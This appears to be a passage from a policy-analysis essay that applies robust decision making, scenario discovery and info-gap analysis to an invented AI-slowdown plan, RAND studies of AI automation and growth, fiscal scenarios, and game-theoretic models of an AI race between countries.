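These methods have clearly changed how the Bureau of Reclamation does its analysis. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the bureau began exploring them in the 2012 study. By 2026 it was using them in a formal federal review. It is harder to tell whether they changed the government's decisions. Two-year rules inside a ten-year framework look like adaptive planning, but officials might have chosen short-term rules anyway because the states had not agreed on anything longer.

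Most of the evidence about the Inland Empire agency comes from RAND, which describes the work as very helpful to the agency. Lempert and colleagues say the work built support for the new plan, even among customers who doubted climate change, and that many other water agencies have since begun to use the method. The agency's choice of plan gives some independent support to the claim that managers used the results. They could have removed nearly all the failures by adopting every early investment on the list, but they chose an easier plan that left some failures, so they seem to have weighed the risk against the difficulty of reducing it.

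RAND researchers also held workshops with the agency. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents them, partly to help refine the approach. Workshops can show whether managers understand an analysis and find it useful. To learn whether it changed their decision, researchers would also need to know what the managers would have done without it, perhaps by following a similar agency that planned in the usual way.

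The terrorism insurance case has the same gap. Lempert and colleagues report that their analysis contributed significantly to the debate in Congress, which renewed the federal guarantee. But Congress had created the guarantee because insurers were dropping terrorism cover after the 2001 attacks, and the loss of cover threatened the economies of places such as Manhattan. Members who still worried about this had a reason to renew the guarantee regardless of its cost to taxpayers.

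## A constructed AI slowdown plan tested by all three methods

An AI plan with three uncertain assumptions and a one-line formula is small enough to work through by hand, unlike the Colorado study, whose results come from thousands of runs of a large computer model. The example also shows how robust decision making, scenario discovery and info-gap analysis can give different advice about the same plan. Hall and colleagues compared two of these methods on climate policy. All the numbers here are invented for illustration, and neither plan stands for a real proposal.

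### The plan and its fallback

Plan P is an international slowdown of AI development that lasts *D* years and covers a share *a* of the world's frontier computing power. Meanwhile, safety researchers work at a rate *r*, where *r* = 1 is the rate the planners expect. The world needs 8 years' worth of safety research at the expected rate before superintelligence arrives.

The slowdown buys time until it ends or until developers outside it catch up, whichever comes first. Suppose the members stop when they are one year ahead, meaning a year's work with all of the frontier computing power. Outsiders with a tenth of that power need ten years to do the same work, and outsiders with a fifth need five. In general they need 1/(1 − *a*) years, so the time bought is

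*t* = min(*D*, 1/(1 − *a*))

and the plan's benefit is

benefit of P = 100 × min(1, *rt*/8)

The design values are *D* = 10, *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 1. The slowdown then adds ten years, and the researchers finish with two years to spare.

Plan Q, the fallback, has no agreement and relies on a crash programme that gains 4 years' worth of research if the work goes at the expected rate. Slow research would reduce the gain from Q too, so its benefit is 50*r*. Four years is generous for a plan without an agreement. In Greenblatt's scheme, the US government can secure one to three years of lead time for safety work, and a leading AI company only two to nine months.

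The formula for catching up is crude. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one team member's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. By the formula, such a project would need 200 years to catch up. Yet the post puts the risk that some secret project overtakes the agreement, or gets on track to do so, at around 20%. Small projects are a concern partly because they can use other people's research. The post estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to them in usable form if the agreement's members published their algorithms, and 7% under the strictest secrecy. A realistic value of *a* would have to count borrowed knowledge as well as hidden chips.

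### Why testing one assumption at a time misleads

Suppose each assumption can fall short, alone or together with others. The slowdown might last 5 years instead of 10, it might cover 80% of computing power instead of 90%, or research might proceed at half the expected rate.

| What falls short | Benefit of P |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Length only | 62.5 |
| Coverage only | 62.5 |
| Research rate only | 62.5 |
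| Length and coverage | 62.5 |
| Length and research rate | 31.25 |
| Coverage and research rate | 31.25 |
| All three | 31.25 |

Shortfalls in length, coverage and research rate each lower the plan's score by 37.5 points when tested alone, and none takes it below 50. Testing them in pairs reveals differences that the single tests miss. Length and coverage both limit the time bought, so if the agreement is going to end after five years anyway, it does no further harm that outsiders would catch up in year five. The research rate multiplies whatever time is left, so halving both the rate and the time leaves a quarter of the research.

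This matters when someone tries to repair the plan. Suppose negotiators have a five-year agreement that covers 80% of computing power. Extending it to ten years would win back nothing, because outsiders would still catch up in year five. Negotiators relying on the single tests would wrongly expect the extension to win back 37.5 points. Raising coverage to 90% without an extension would also win back nothing. Speeding up the research by a fifth looks less ambitious, but it would raise the benefit to 75 straight away.

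Testing one shortfall at a time also makes the plan's safety margin look bigger than it is. The plan loses no benefit if the slowdown is 20% shorter than planned, or if the research is 20% slower. But each shortfall uses up the same two spare years, so if both happen, the benefit falls to 80.

Statisticians call this kind of test one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed more than 100 papers on the value of flexibility in investments and found that most analysts rely on it too heavily. They point out that it misses joint effects even in a formula as simple as quantity times price. Plan P has the same structure because it multiplies research rate by time.

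The problem gets worse as the number of assumptions grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture all combinations of three inputs as a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the faces but not the corners, where all three inputs are extreme at once. Every point the analyst tries lies within a sphere that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. The test of Plan P starts at a corner, because the plan's design values are also its best ones, but it still covers only the edges leading away from that corner. For a plan with ten assumptions and three possible values for each, a one-at-a-time test would try 21 of the 59,049 combinations.

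Similarly, nobody can test a scaffold of several coupled stairs by shaking one stair at a time, an image that *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) repeats from Savage's *The Flaw of Averages*.

Modellers still have some good reasons to change one input at a time. Any change in the result must come from that input, which makes the test easy to explain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses this method in a supplement to a model of an AI pause between two rival countries. In that model, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or after about 11 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Such a run is a good way to learn that the growth of computing power matters, but it cannot show what would happen if computing power grew faster and monitoring also cost more than expected.

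Testing two assumptions at a time would have caught the surprises in plan P. But ten assumptions make 45 pairs, and testing every pair still would not show what happens when three assumptions fail together.

### Running 27 futures

Plan P is simple enough to test every combination. The ensemble uses three values for each assumption:

- *D* is 2.5, 5 or 10 years.
- *a* is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, so that outsiders catch up after 2.5, 5 or 10 years.
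- *r* is 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

That makes 27 futures. The shorter of the two time limits is the one that counts, so the nine combinations of *D* and *a* produce only three different amounts of time, and all the results fit in a small table.

| | Combinations of *D* and *a* | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P buys 2.5 years | 5 | 15.6 | 25 | 31.25 |
| P buys 5 years | 3 | 31.25 | 50 | 62.5 |
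| P buys 10 years | 1 | 62.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | all 9 | 25 | 40 | 50 |

Suppose a benefit of 50 counts as good enough. P and Q then each succeed in 9 of the 27 futures. Both succeed in four futures, each succeeds alone in five, and neither succeeds in the other 13. Q succeeds only if research goes at full speed, while P can succeed with slower research if the slowdown provides enough time.

Varying one factor at a time from the design values would have tested seven of these futures and found that P fails in two. It would have found no failures from changing the research rate, because P still scores 62.5 when research goes at half speed and everything else stays at its design value. But in the full ensemble, P fails in eight of the nine futures with half-speed research.

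The choice between the plans depends on the measure. The better result is in bold.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 15.6 | **25** |
| Average score | **39.0** | 38.3 |
| Largest regret | **18.75** | 60 |
| Futures scoring at least 40 | 9 | **18** |
| Futures scoring at least 50 | 9 | 9 |
| Futures scoring at least 60 | **6** | 0 |

The tie at a threshold of 50 is fragile. P scores exactly 50 in three futures and Q in nine, so a slightly higher threshold would leave P with six successes and Q with none. At a threshold of 40, Q succeeds twice as often as P.

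The plans differ more clearly in regret. P's largest regret is 18.75 points, which occurs when the slowdown buys 2.5 years and research goes at full speed, so that P scores 31.25 and Q scores 50. Q's largest regret is 60 points, which occurs when the slowdown works as designed and research is a little slow, so that P scores 100 and Q scores 40. But Q's regret exceeds 12.5 points only in futures that combine a ten-year slowdown with 90% coverage.

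### Describing the failures

Two overlapping boxes, *D* = 2.5 and *a* = 0.6, contain 15 of P's 18 failures. Each box holds nine futures, and P fails in all of them, so each has a density of 100% and a coverage of 50%. Three of the futures are in both boxes.

Unlike the three conditions in the Inland Empire study, each of these is enough on its own to make the plan fail. P fails if the slowdown lasts only two and a half years or if outsiders hold 40% of the computing power, however well everything else goes. A government would benefit from monitoring length and coverage separately and preparing a response for each.

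The three failures outside the first two boxes all occur when research runs at half speed and the slowdown gains five years. Setting aside the futures in those boxes leaves 12, and a third box for half-speed research would contain four of them, including the three failures. Its density of 75% makes it a weaker warning than the other boxes, but leaving it out would wrongly suggest that the research rate is harmless, as the one-at-a-time test did.

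The analysts could also label the futures by whether P does worse than Q. It does worse in 15 futures, and the boxes *D* = 2.5 and *a* = 0.6 contain exactly those 15. In the formulas, slow research reduces both plans' results by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which plan is better. P beats Q whenever it gains more than four years, which requires a slowdown that lasts more than four years and covers more than 75% of computing power. A negotiator could use this rule directly. The research rate does affect whether the better plan is good enough.

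### How trimming a range changes the answer

Suppose an adviser objects that governments would never sign an agreement so weak that it collapses after two and a half years, and the analysts drop *D* = 2.5. This removes nine futures and leaves 18. P had failed in all nine, so it now succeeds in 9 of 18, while Q succeeds in only 6. P now has a clear lead, although the two plans were tied before and neither has changed.

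Another adviser might find a ten-year agreement just as hard to believe. If *D* = 10 is dropped instead, P succeeds in 4 of 18 futures and Q in 6. The result on regret also reverses, because Q's largest regret falls from 60 to 12.5 while P's stays at 18.75.

| | P succeeds | Q succeeds | P's largest regret | Q's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 futures | 33% | 33% | 18.75 | 60 |
| Without *D* = 2.5 | 50% | 33% | 18.75 | 60 |
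| Without *D* = 10 | 22% | 33% | 18.75 | 12.5 |

The range chosen for *D* implicitly assigns probabilities, as the ranges in the RAND sustainability study did. An early collapse has a weight of one third in the full grid and zero in the trimmed one. If the other values remain equally likely, P succeeds more often than Q whenever the chance of an early collapse is below one third. P and Q tied in the full grid because it happened to give an early collapse exactly that chance. Knowing the one-third threshold would be more useful to a government than knowing that the plans tied.

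The same thing has happened in real planning problems. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier airport study in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but worse over a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a study of a reservoir in Tanzania, found that different groups of climate scenarios led to designs that differed in important ways.

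McPhail and colleagues' own results are more reassuring. They tested 4,611 ways for an imaginary town to limit its pollution of a lake, using 300 sets of scenarios that covered the possible futures in different ways. The choice of scenarios often changed a strategy's robustness score by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on how the strategies ranked. That helps someone weeding out the worst of several thousand options. It helps less with a choice between two plans with close scores, because a ranking of thousands can stay nearly the same while the top two change places. The scores also changed more on measures with sharp thresholds than on smooth ones, which suggests taking extra care with plans whose results could worsen abruptly.

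The grid also assumes, less obviously, that length and coverage vary independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* warns that analyses meant to avoid judgments about likelihood still contain such assumptions. An agreement that many developers refuse to join may also end early. If length and coverage always moved together, with 2.5 years paired with 60% coverage, 5 years with 80% and 10 years with 90%, only nine futures would be possible. P would succeed in five of them and Q in three.

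P does better when problems with length and coverage occur together, because each sets a time limit and only the shorter limit matters. When length and coverage vary independently, at least one of them is more likely to be bad. A link between early collapse and slow research would not help P in this way, because those two shortfalls multiply.

### Letting everything slip by the same fraction

The info-gap analysis starts from the design values. At a horizon of uncertainty *h*, the slowdown's length and the research rate can each fall by up to a fraction *h*, and the outsiders' share of computing power can rise by up to the same fraction. At *h* = 0.2, for example, the slowdown may last as little as 8 years, research may run at as little as 80% of the expected rate, and outsiders may have up to 12% of the computing power instead of 10%.

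The slowdown then lasts 10(1 − *h*) years in the worst case, and outsiders catch up after 10/(1 + *h*) years. The first number is never larger than the second, so the length of the agreement always sets the limit. The worst-case benefits are

P: min(100, 125(1 − *h*)²)

Q: 50(1 − *h*)

P's formula has a square because two shortfalls multiply, while Q has only one shortfall. P starts higher, but the square makes it fall faster. The last row of the table shows a variant of P in which coverage itself falls by the fraction *h*.

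| *h* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 80 | 61 | 45 | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| Q | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| P, if coverage falls by *h* | 100 | 59 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

P's robustness, the largest *h* at which it is still sure to deliver the required benefit, is about 0.37 for a benefit of 50 points and about 0.11 for 100. Q can reach 50 points only if research goes exactly as expected, so its robustness for that benefit is zero. The two plans' robustness curves cross at *h* = 0.6, where both are sure to deliver 20 points. An analyst would therefore recommend P to any government that needs more than 20 points, which is much stronger support for P than the analysis of the 27 futures provided.

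Much of that endorsement comes from how the analyst chose to measure a shortfall in coverage. A 10% shortfall meant the outsiders' share rose from 10% to 11%. The analyst could just as naturally have taken it to mean that coverage fell by 10%, from 90% to 81%, which raises the outsiders' share to 19%. Coverage then sets the limit instead of length, and P drops much faster, with its robustness for a benefit of 50 falling from 0.37 to 0.13. The curves now cross at *h* = 0.17 and a benefit of about 42, so a government that needs 40 points should choose Q.

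Both crossings mark the boundary found in the 27 futures. P loses its lead in the first version when the agreement shrinks to four years, and in the second when coverage falls to 75%, so that outsiders catch up in four years. The crossing points look so different because research has slowed to 40% of the expected rate in one case and only to 83% in the other. Info-gap analysts can spare readers some confusion by converting *h* back into years and shares before reporting it.

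The first version also shows why Sniedovich calls the method local. A robustness of 0.37 guarantees success in only two of the 27 futures, those in which the slowdown's length and coverage match the design and research proceeds at 80% or 100% of the expected rate. The ensemble also included futures in which outsiders hold 40% of computing power, four times their share in the design. Including those futures would require an *h* of 3, far above the value at which the length of the slowdown and the research rate fall to zero. An analyst who relied only on the first curve would not learn that poor coverage alone can make the plan fail.

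### When unfinished research is worth nothing

In the formula used so far, half of the research gives half of the benefit. This relationship was fixed rather than sampled, and the safety problem may not work that way. A partial solution to alignment may give no protection against superintelligence. In that case, the benefit is 100 if researchers complete all 8 years' worth of research, and 0 if they don't.

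P now succeeds in 2 of the 27 futures, and Q in none. To succeed, P needs ten years of slowdown and research at 80% or more of the expected rate. Its info-gap curve stays at 100 until *h* is about 0.11, then drops straight to zero. The curve declined gently before, with the same values for the plan's length, coverage and research rate.

At the same time, the choice between the plans becomes easier. Q scores zero in every future, so P never does worse and has zero regret. But P still fails in 25 of the 27 futures, which its regret does not show.

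The error could also run the other way. Perhaps the first few years of research would fix the most dangerous problems, and later years would add less and less. One formula for this is

benefit = 100 × √(research completed/8)

with a maximum of 100. A quarter of the research then gives half of the benefit. Q now reaches 50 in all 27 futures, and P in 22. Several of these scores are exactly 50, but Q stays narrowly ahead, by 18 futures to 17, even if they count as failures.

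| How research pays off | P succeeds | Q succeeds | P's robustness for a benefit of 50 | P's score if the slowdown lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 9 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 0.37 | 62.5 |
| Only when complete | 2 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Mostly early on | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 0.55 | 79 |

A negotiator would care most about the last column. If talks can produce only a five-year agreement, that agreement may provide either most of the benefit the planners hoped for or none of it.

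Each view has some support. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that it might take hundreds or thousands of years of human-speed progress to solve alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes, which sounds more like a threshold. It also expresses doubt that research on one kind of AI will carry over to the next. If a long slowdown had come before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, safety researchers might have had to throw away most of the work they did during it. If so, a year of research late in a slowdown could be worth more than several early ones. Greenblatt, by contrast, recommends concentrating on plans that have only months of lead time or very little institutional support. That advice makes sense only if a small amount of safety work is worth having.

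The formula also assumes that plan P's outsiders work with a fixed amount of computing power for as long as the slowdown lasts. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year. If the outsiders' capacity did the same, they would catch up in about three years instead of ten. P would then score about 37 with all three of its assumptions at their design values, which is less than Q's score. P's score also can't go below zero, so the formula rules out a failed slowdown leaving the world worse off than no slowdown.

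Gan's own results depend heavily on one such rule. In a model of a leading country and a follower, the rule determines whether the danger ends when one of them completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it does, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country carries on and can still cause a disaster, the pause cuts the chance from 99% to 79%. Gan states that the first version of the rule is an assumption, not a result of the model.

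No sample of *D*, *a* and *r*, however large, could have revealed any of this, because every run used the same formula. The shape of P's degradation curve came from an assumption about the problem, which analysts could test only if they thought to question it. The practical remedy is to write down several rival formulas, run the whole ensemble under each, and report the results separately rather than pool them. Pooled across the three versions of how research pays off, P succeeds in 33 of 81 futures and Q in 36, but those totals would be different if the analysts had thought of a second kind of threshold.

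## RAND's robust decision making study of AI and automation policy

In the RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used robust decision making to examine which kinds of automation governments should encourage if they want economic growth without a large rise in inequality. Nobody knows how fast AI will spread or how much more productive it will make the economy. Sytsma thinks competition between the United States and China could push AI into widespread use before governments have a coherent policy. Sytsma therefore tested 81 packages of incentives across thousands of futures.

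### Two kinds of automation

Sytsma's model treats production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In horizontal automation, machines take over tasks that people did, such as when a company's customers start talking to an AI system instead of a clerk. In vertical automation, machines get better at tasks they already do, such as when the company replaces that system with a more capable one. Governments can speed up or slow down either kind, for example through taxes, research funding or regulation.

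An invented economy, much simpler than Sytsma's, shows why the difference matters. Machines do a share *b* of the tasks and people do the rest. The total work that machines can do is *M*, and people can do 1 unit. Each group spreads its work evenly over its tasks. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another, just as extra engines don't help a car factory that has run out of wheels. For one moderate degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of one half), the formula is

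output = 50 / (*b*²/*M* + (1 − *b*)²)

The 50 only sets the starting output to 100. If employers pay workers what their work adds to output, workers receive the fraction (1 − *b*)² / (*b*²/*M* + (1 − *b*)²) of output.

| | *M* | *b* | Output | Workers' share | Workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Vertical: machines become twice as productive | 2 | 50% | 133 | 67% | 89 |
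| Horizontal: machines take over more tasks | 1 | 60% | 96 | 31% | 30 |
| Both | 2 | 60% | 147 | 47% | 69 |

Vertical automation raises workers' pay because human work becomes the scarce input. Horizontal automation alone slightly lowers output because it spreads the same machines over more tasks. Firms would do it only if something like a subsidy made it profitable. Once the machines have improved, giving them more tasks raises output from 133 to 147 but cuts workers' pay from 89 to 69, so a government has to choose between growth and equality.

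The result changes if the tasks can easily replace one another. With an elasticity of 2 instead of one half, doubling the machines' productivity raises output to 146 and pay to 60, but the workers' share falls from 50% to 41%. Whether vertical automation helps workers then depends on whether one measures their pay or their share. *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025), which uses a different task-based model, also found that wages and labour's share of income are not directly linked, and that governments can to a large extent influence them separately.

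### What held up across the futures

Sytsma varied several uncertain quantities, including the degree of complementarity, the rate of automation and the size of productivity improvements. Sytsma scored each package on yearly growth in income and inequality, on regret, and on how often it reached a desired outcome. RAND's summary calls this last measure a probability, but it depends on which futures the analyst includes, as do the counts in the sustainability study.

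All of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. People who care mostly about growth and people who care mostly about inequality could therefore agree on this part of the policy.

Policymakers would still have to decide whether to encourage or restrain horizontal automation. A comprehensive package strongly encourages both horizontal and vertical automation, while a targeted one encourages vertical automation and moderately restrains horizontal automation. Sytsma found that the choice depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

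The invented economy suggests why it matters how fast automation spreads. When machines are twice as productive, output peaks at 150, with machines doing two thirds of the tasks. If automation would otherwise stop at half the tasks, a subsidy could raise output from 133 to 150, but it would cut workers' pay from 89 to 50. If automation would reach two thirds without a subsidy, one that pushed it to three quarters would lower output to 145 and pay to 26.

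Sytsma suggests the targeted approach particularly for governments that want to manage inequality while at least maintaining historical growth. In the RAND newsletter summary *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025), Sytsma argues that policymakers can make informed choices about incentives now, without knowing exactly how AI will develop. The argument is more convincing for vertical automation than for horizontal automation, where the right choice depends on two things nobody knows yet.

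Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, provide some independent support for the emphasis on vertical automation. They examined key sectors of the American economy and found that past productivity growth came mainly from improvements in machines. On individual tasks, machines' productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. But they also conclude that automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, so the benefits of the two kinds of automation are hard to separate. Their history also doesn't show that subsidies are needed, because firms may have had enough reason to improve their machines anyway.

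### Fewer ways to reach a higher target

Several kinds of policy can achieve moderate growth in Sytsma's model. As the target rises towards growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy, success requires increasingly specific technological conditions and policies, even if the government accepts a larger rise in inequality.

Some narrowing is unavoidable, since any future that meets a high target also meets every lower one. The narrowing doesn't show how much growth a government would lose by just missing the right conditions. Suppose analysts test two policies, each in ten futures. Under the gradual policy, growth ranges from 1% to 5.5% in steps of half a point. Under the cliff-edge policy, growth is 5.5% in two futures and 2% in the other eight.

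| Growth target | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual policy succeeds | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cliff-edge policy succeeds | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Each policy reaches 5% growth in only two futures, but the next best future gives 4.5% under the gradual policy and 2% under the other. As with failure boxes, checking several thresholds helps to tell the policies apart, though less reliably when many factors vary at once.

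Sytsma's finding about moderate growth is mildly reassuring. A country that aims for transformative growth and misses may still do reasonably well if its package is also one that delivers moderate growth. The strong vertical incentives would be the same in either case.

A second study gives a more direct picture of partial success, and a less reassuring one. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, used a different model to compare two extremes. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, it can replace them, including as researchers, and can make copies of itself. Sytsma simulated both from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges:

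| Uncertain quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Human workers that one AI agent can match | 1 to 10 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Full-time AI agents per unit of computing hardware | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Earliest year in which agents can start to multiply faster than the hardware | 2026 to 2030 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. A regression tree, related to the classification trees used in scenario discovery, identified investment in computing and the number of agents per unit of hardware as the most important factors.

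The benefit varied greatly with the share of AI agents in the research workforce. When agents made up more than 90%, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points according to the report's summary, or more than 15 according to its introduction. When they made up between 10 and 50%, the advantage was marginal. Sytsma attributes this to the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which only a very large number of agents can overcome.

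Part of the apparent cliff comes from measuring AI's role as a share. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the total research workforce is 1/(1 − share) times as large as the human one:

| AI agents' share of researchers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total workforce, as a multiple of the human one | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Raising agents' share of the workforce from 10% to 50% doesn't quite double the workforce, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the workforce by ten. Growth would probably rise less abruptly if plotted against the number of agents. The share is also a result of the simulation, not something a government sets. The simulations that pass 90% are presumably those in which agents were cheap and plentiful, so a country could not expect to reach that share just by setting a more ambitious target.

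### If the incentives only half work

In the first study, Sytsma varied the technological assumptions by degree and in combination, and compared many alternatives, so the study does well on two of the four questions posed at the start and partly answers a third. A government could also try to monitor the two factors that determine the choice between broad and targeted support. The study is less informative about what happens if a government adopts a package and carries it out badly.

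The packages include incentives of different strengths, so the model can give some idea of what a watered-down policy would achieve. But an incentive can also go to the wrong activity. Sytsma recommends developing better ways to tell vertical from horizontal automation at the level of firms or industries. Without them, companies could claim a subsidy for improving their machines and use it to replace workers. The invented economy shows how much this could matter:

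| | *M* | *b* | Output | Workers' share | Workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 1 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Vertical incentive works as designed | 2 | 50% | 133 | 67% | 89 |
| It has half the effect | 1.5 | 50% | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| It has half the effect and also causes horizontal automation | 1.5 | 60% | 125 | 40% | 50 |

An incentive with half the intended effect still delivers more than half of the gains in output and pay. If it also leads machines to take over another tenth of the tasks, workers gain nothing. Yet output is higher than in the row above, so a government that tracked only economic growth would think the policy had improved.

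RAND's summary mentions no rules for changing packages as evidence comes in. Sytsma's results would suit an adaptive policy fairly well, because a government could start with the vertical incentives and decide about horizontal automation once it knew how fast automation was spreading. The same lack of good measurements would make this approach harder.

All the futures in the first study also came from one economic model. Varying the complementarity between tasks changes how that model behaves, but it is not a substitute for trying a rival model. Sytsma's second study uses a different model and has a different emphasis. In its Agent World, machines can do any human job, which resembles horizontal automation taken to its limit. Most of the extra growth comes from lifting the restriction that the first study recommends tightening moderately. The two studies don't contradict each other, because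 the second leaves out inequality. But running the 81 packages through a version of the second model would be a much harder test of the case for vertical automation than adding more futures to the first.

### Fiscal policy in four scenarios

Other economists have looked for robust policies with far fewer futures. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, considered four scenarios for the next 30 years, without giving them probabilities:

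| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Only capital owners in the top fifth |

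With so few scenarios, Dynan and colleagues could examine each one closely enough to find an assumption they might have missed in a large ensemble. In the first scenario, faster growth leaves federal debt at 136% of GDP after 30 years instead of 175%. But 30 points of that 39-point difference come from assuming that government spending grows more slowly than the economy. If all spending kept pace, the difference would be only about 9 points. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because past governments have kept most types of spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP.

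However, four scenarios can't show where a policy stops working. Growth, job losses and the distribution of income all change between the third and fourth, so if a policy succeeds in one and fails in the other, nobody can tell which change was responsible. All four also assume that AI raises productivity substantially. The alternatives that Dynan and colleagues mention but do not analyse are mostly benign: AI has little effect, it helps lower-paid workers most, or people use their higher earnings to work less. None of them combines large job losses with little extra growth, which is roughly what horizontal automation alone produced in the invented economy. A government would then have many people to support and no additional revenue.

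In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) takes a similar approach to employment, arguing that governments should start acting whether AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. This kind of argument can identify policies worth adopting early, but analysts would need to test many more combinations to learn how reliable these policies are.

### Loss of control

A future in which people lose control of AI would count as a failure in Sytsma's first study only if it reduced income growth or increased inequality. The second study assumes that researchers have solved safety and alignment, because its purpose is to estimate how much a country would gain economically if they did.

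Sytsma calculates that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much one dislikes risk. For a society that valued avoiding an AI catastrophe at 100 times its annual GDP, lowering the chance of catastrophe by roughly 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points would be enough. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk differ by far more than this between his best and worst cases. For anyone who finds them plausible, the choice depends much more on how far the restriction would reduce the risk than on the exact growth rate.

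Sytsma also estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that reaching Agent World a year earlier could be worth about 60% of annual GDP. On the same valuation, a year's delay would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. But the country that delayed would bear the whole cost of lost growth, while the reduction in risk would benefit everyone and could disappear if a rival went ahead.

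## Models of the AI race and what they show about failing assumptions

A country that gives up growth for safety needs its rivals to hold back as well. In the constructed plan P, the length and coverage of the slowdown were simply inputs that could turn out well or badly. Game theorists try to explain such outcomes by working out whether each party would want to keep its side of a bargain. Their models could supply some of the relationships needed to stress-test an AI agreement.

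Formal models of the AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Three recent models in this tradition give exact conditions under which restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

### Two countries and one prize

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most mental work. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The winner gets a payoff of *A* and the loser gets *B*. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but a cautious country facing an accelerating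 one wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both payoffs by *c*.

| A country's situation | Expected payoff | With invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is cautious | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 76 − *c* |
| It is cautious, its rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 44 − *c* |
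| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings and pays *c*. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium when

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With the invented values, the threshold is 16. Below it, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both were cautious. Above it, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the countries need to trust each other enough to reach mutual caution, the better one.

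In this model, no value of the cost *c* is high enough to rule out a race. A country whose rival accelerates incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so it might as well compete. This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing. If the second country added more than 16 points of cost, a country would stay cautious even against an accelerating rival.

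### Moving one parameter until the race stops

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Even a mutual pause ends with one of them building superintelligence, but without any risk of catastrophe. A country that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Four quantities are uncertain:

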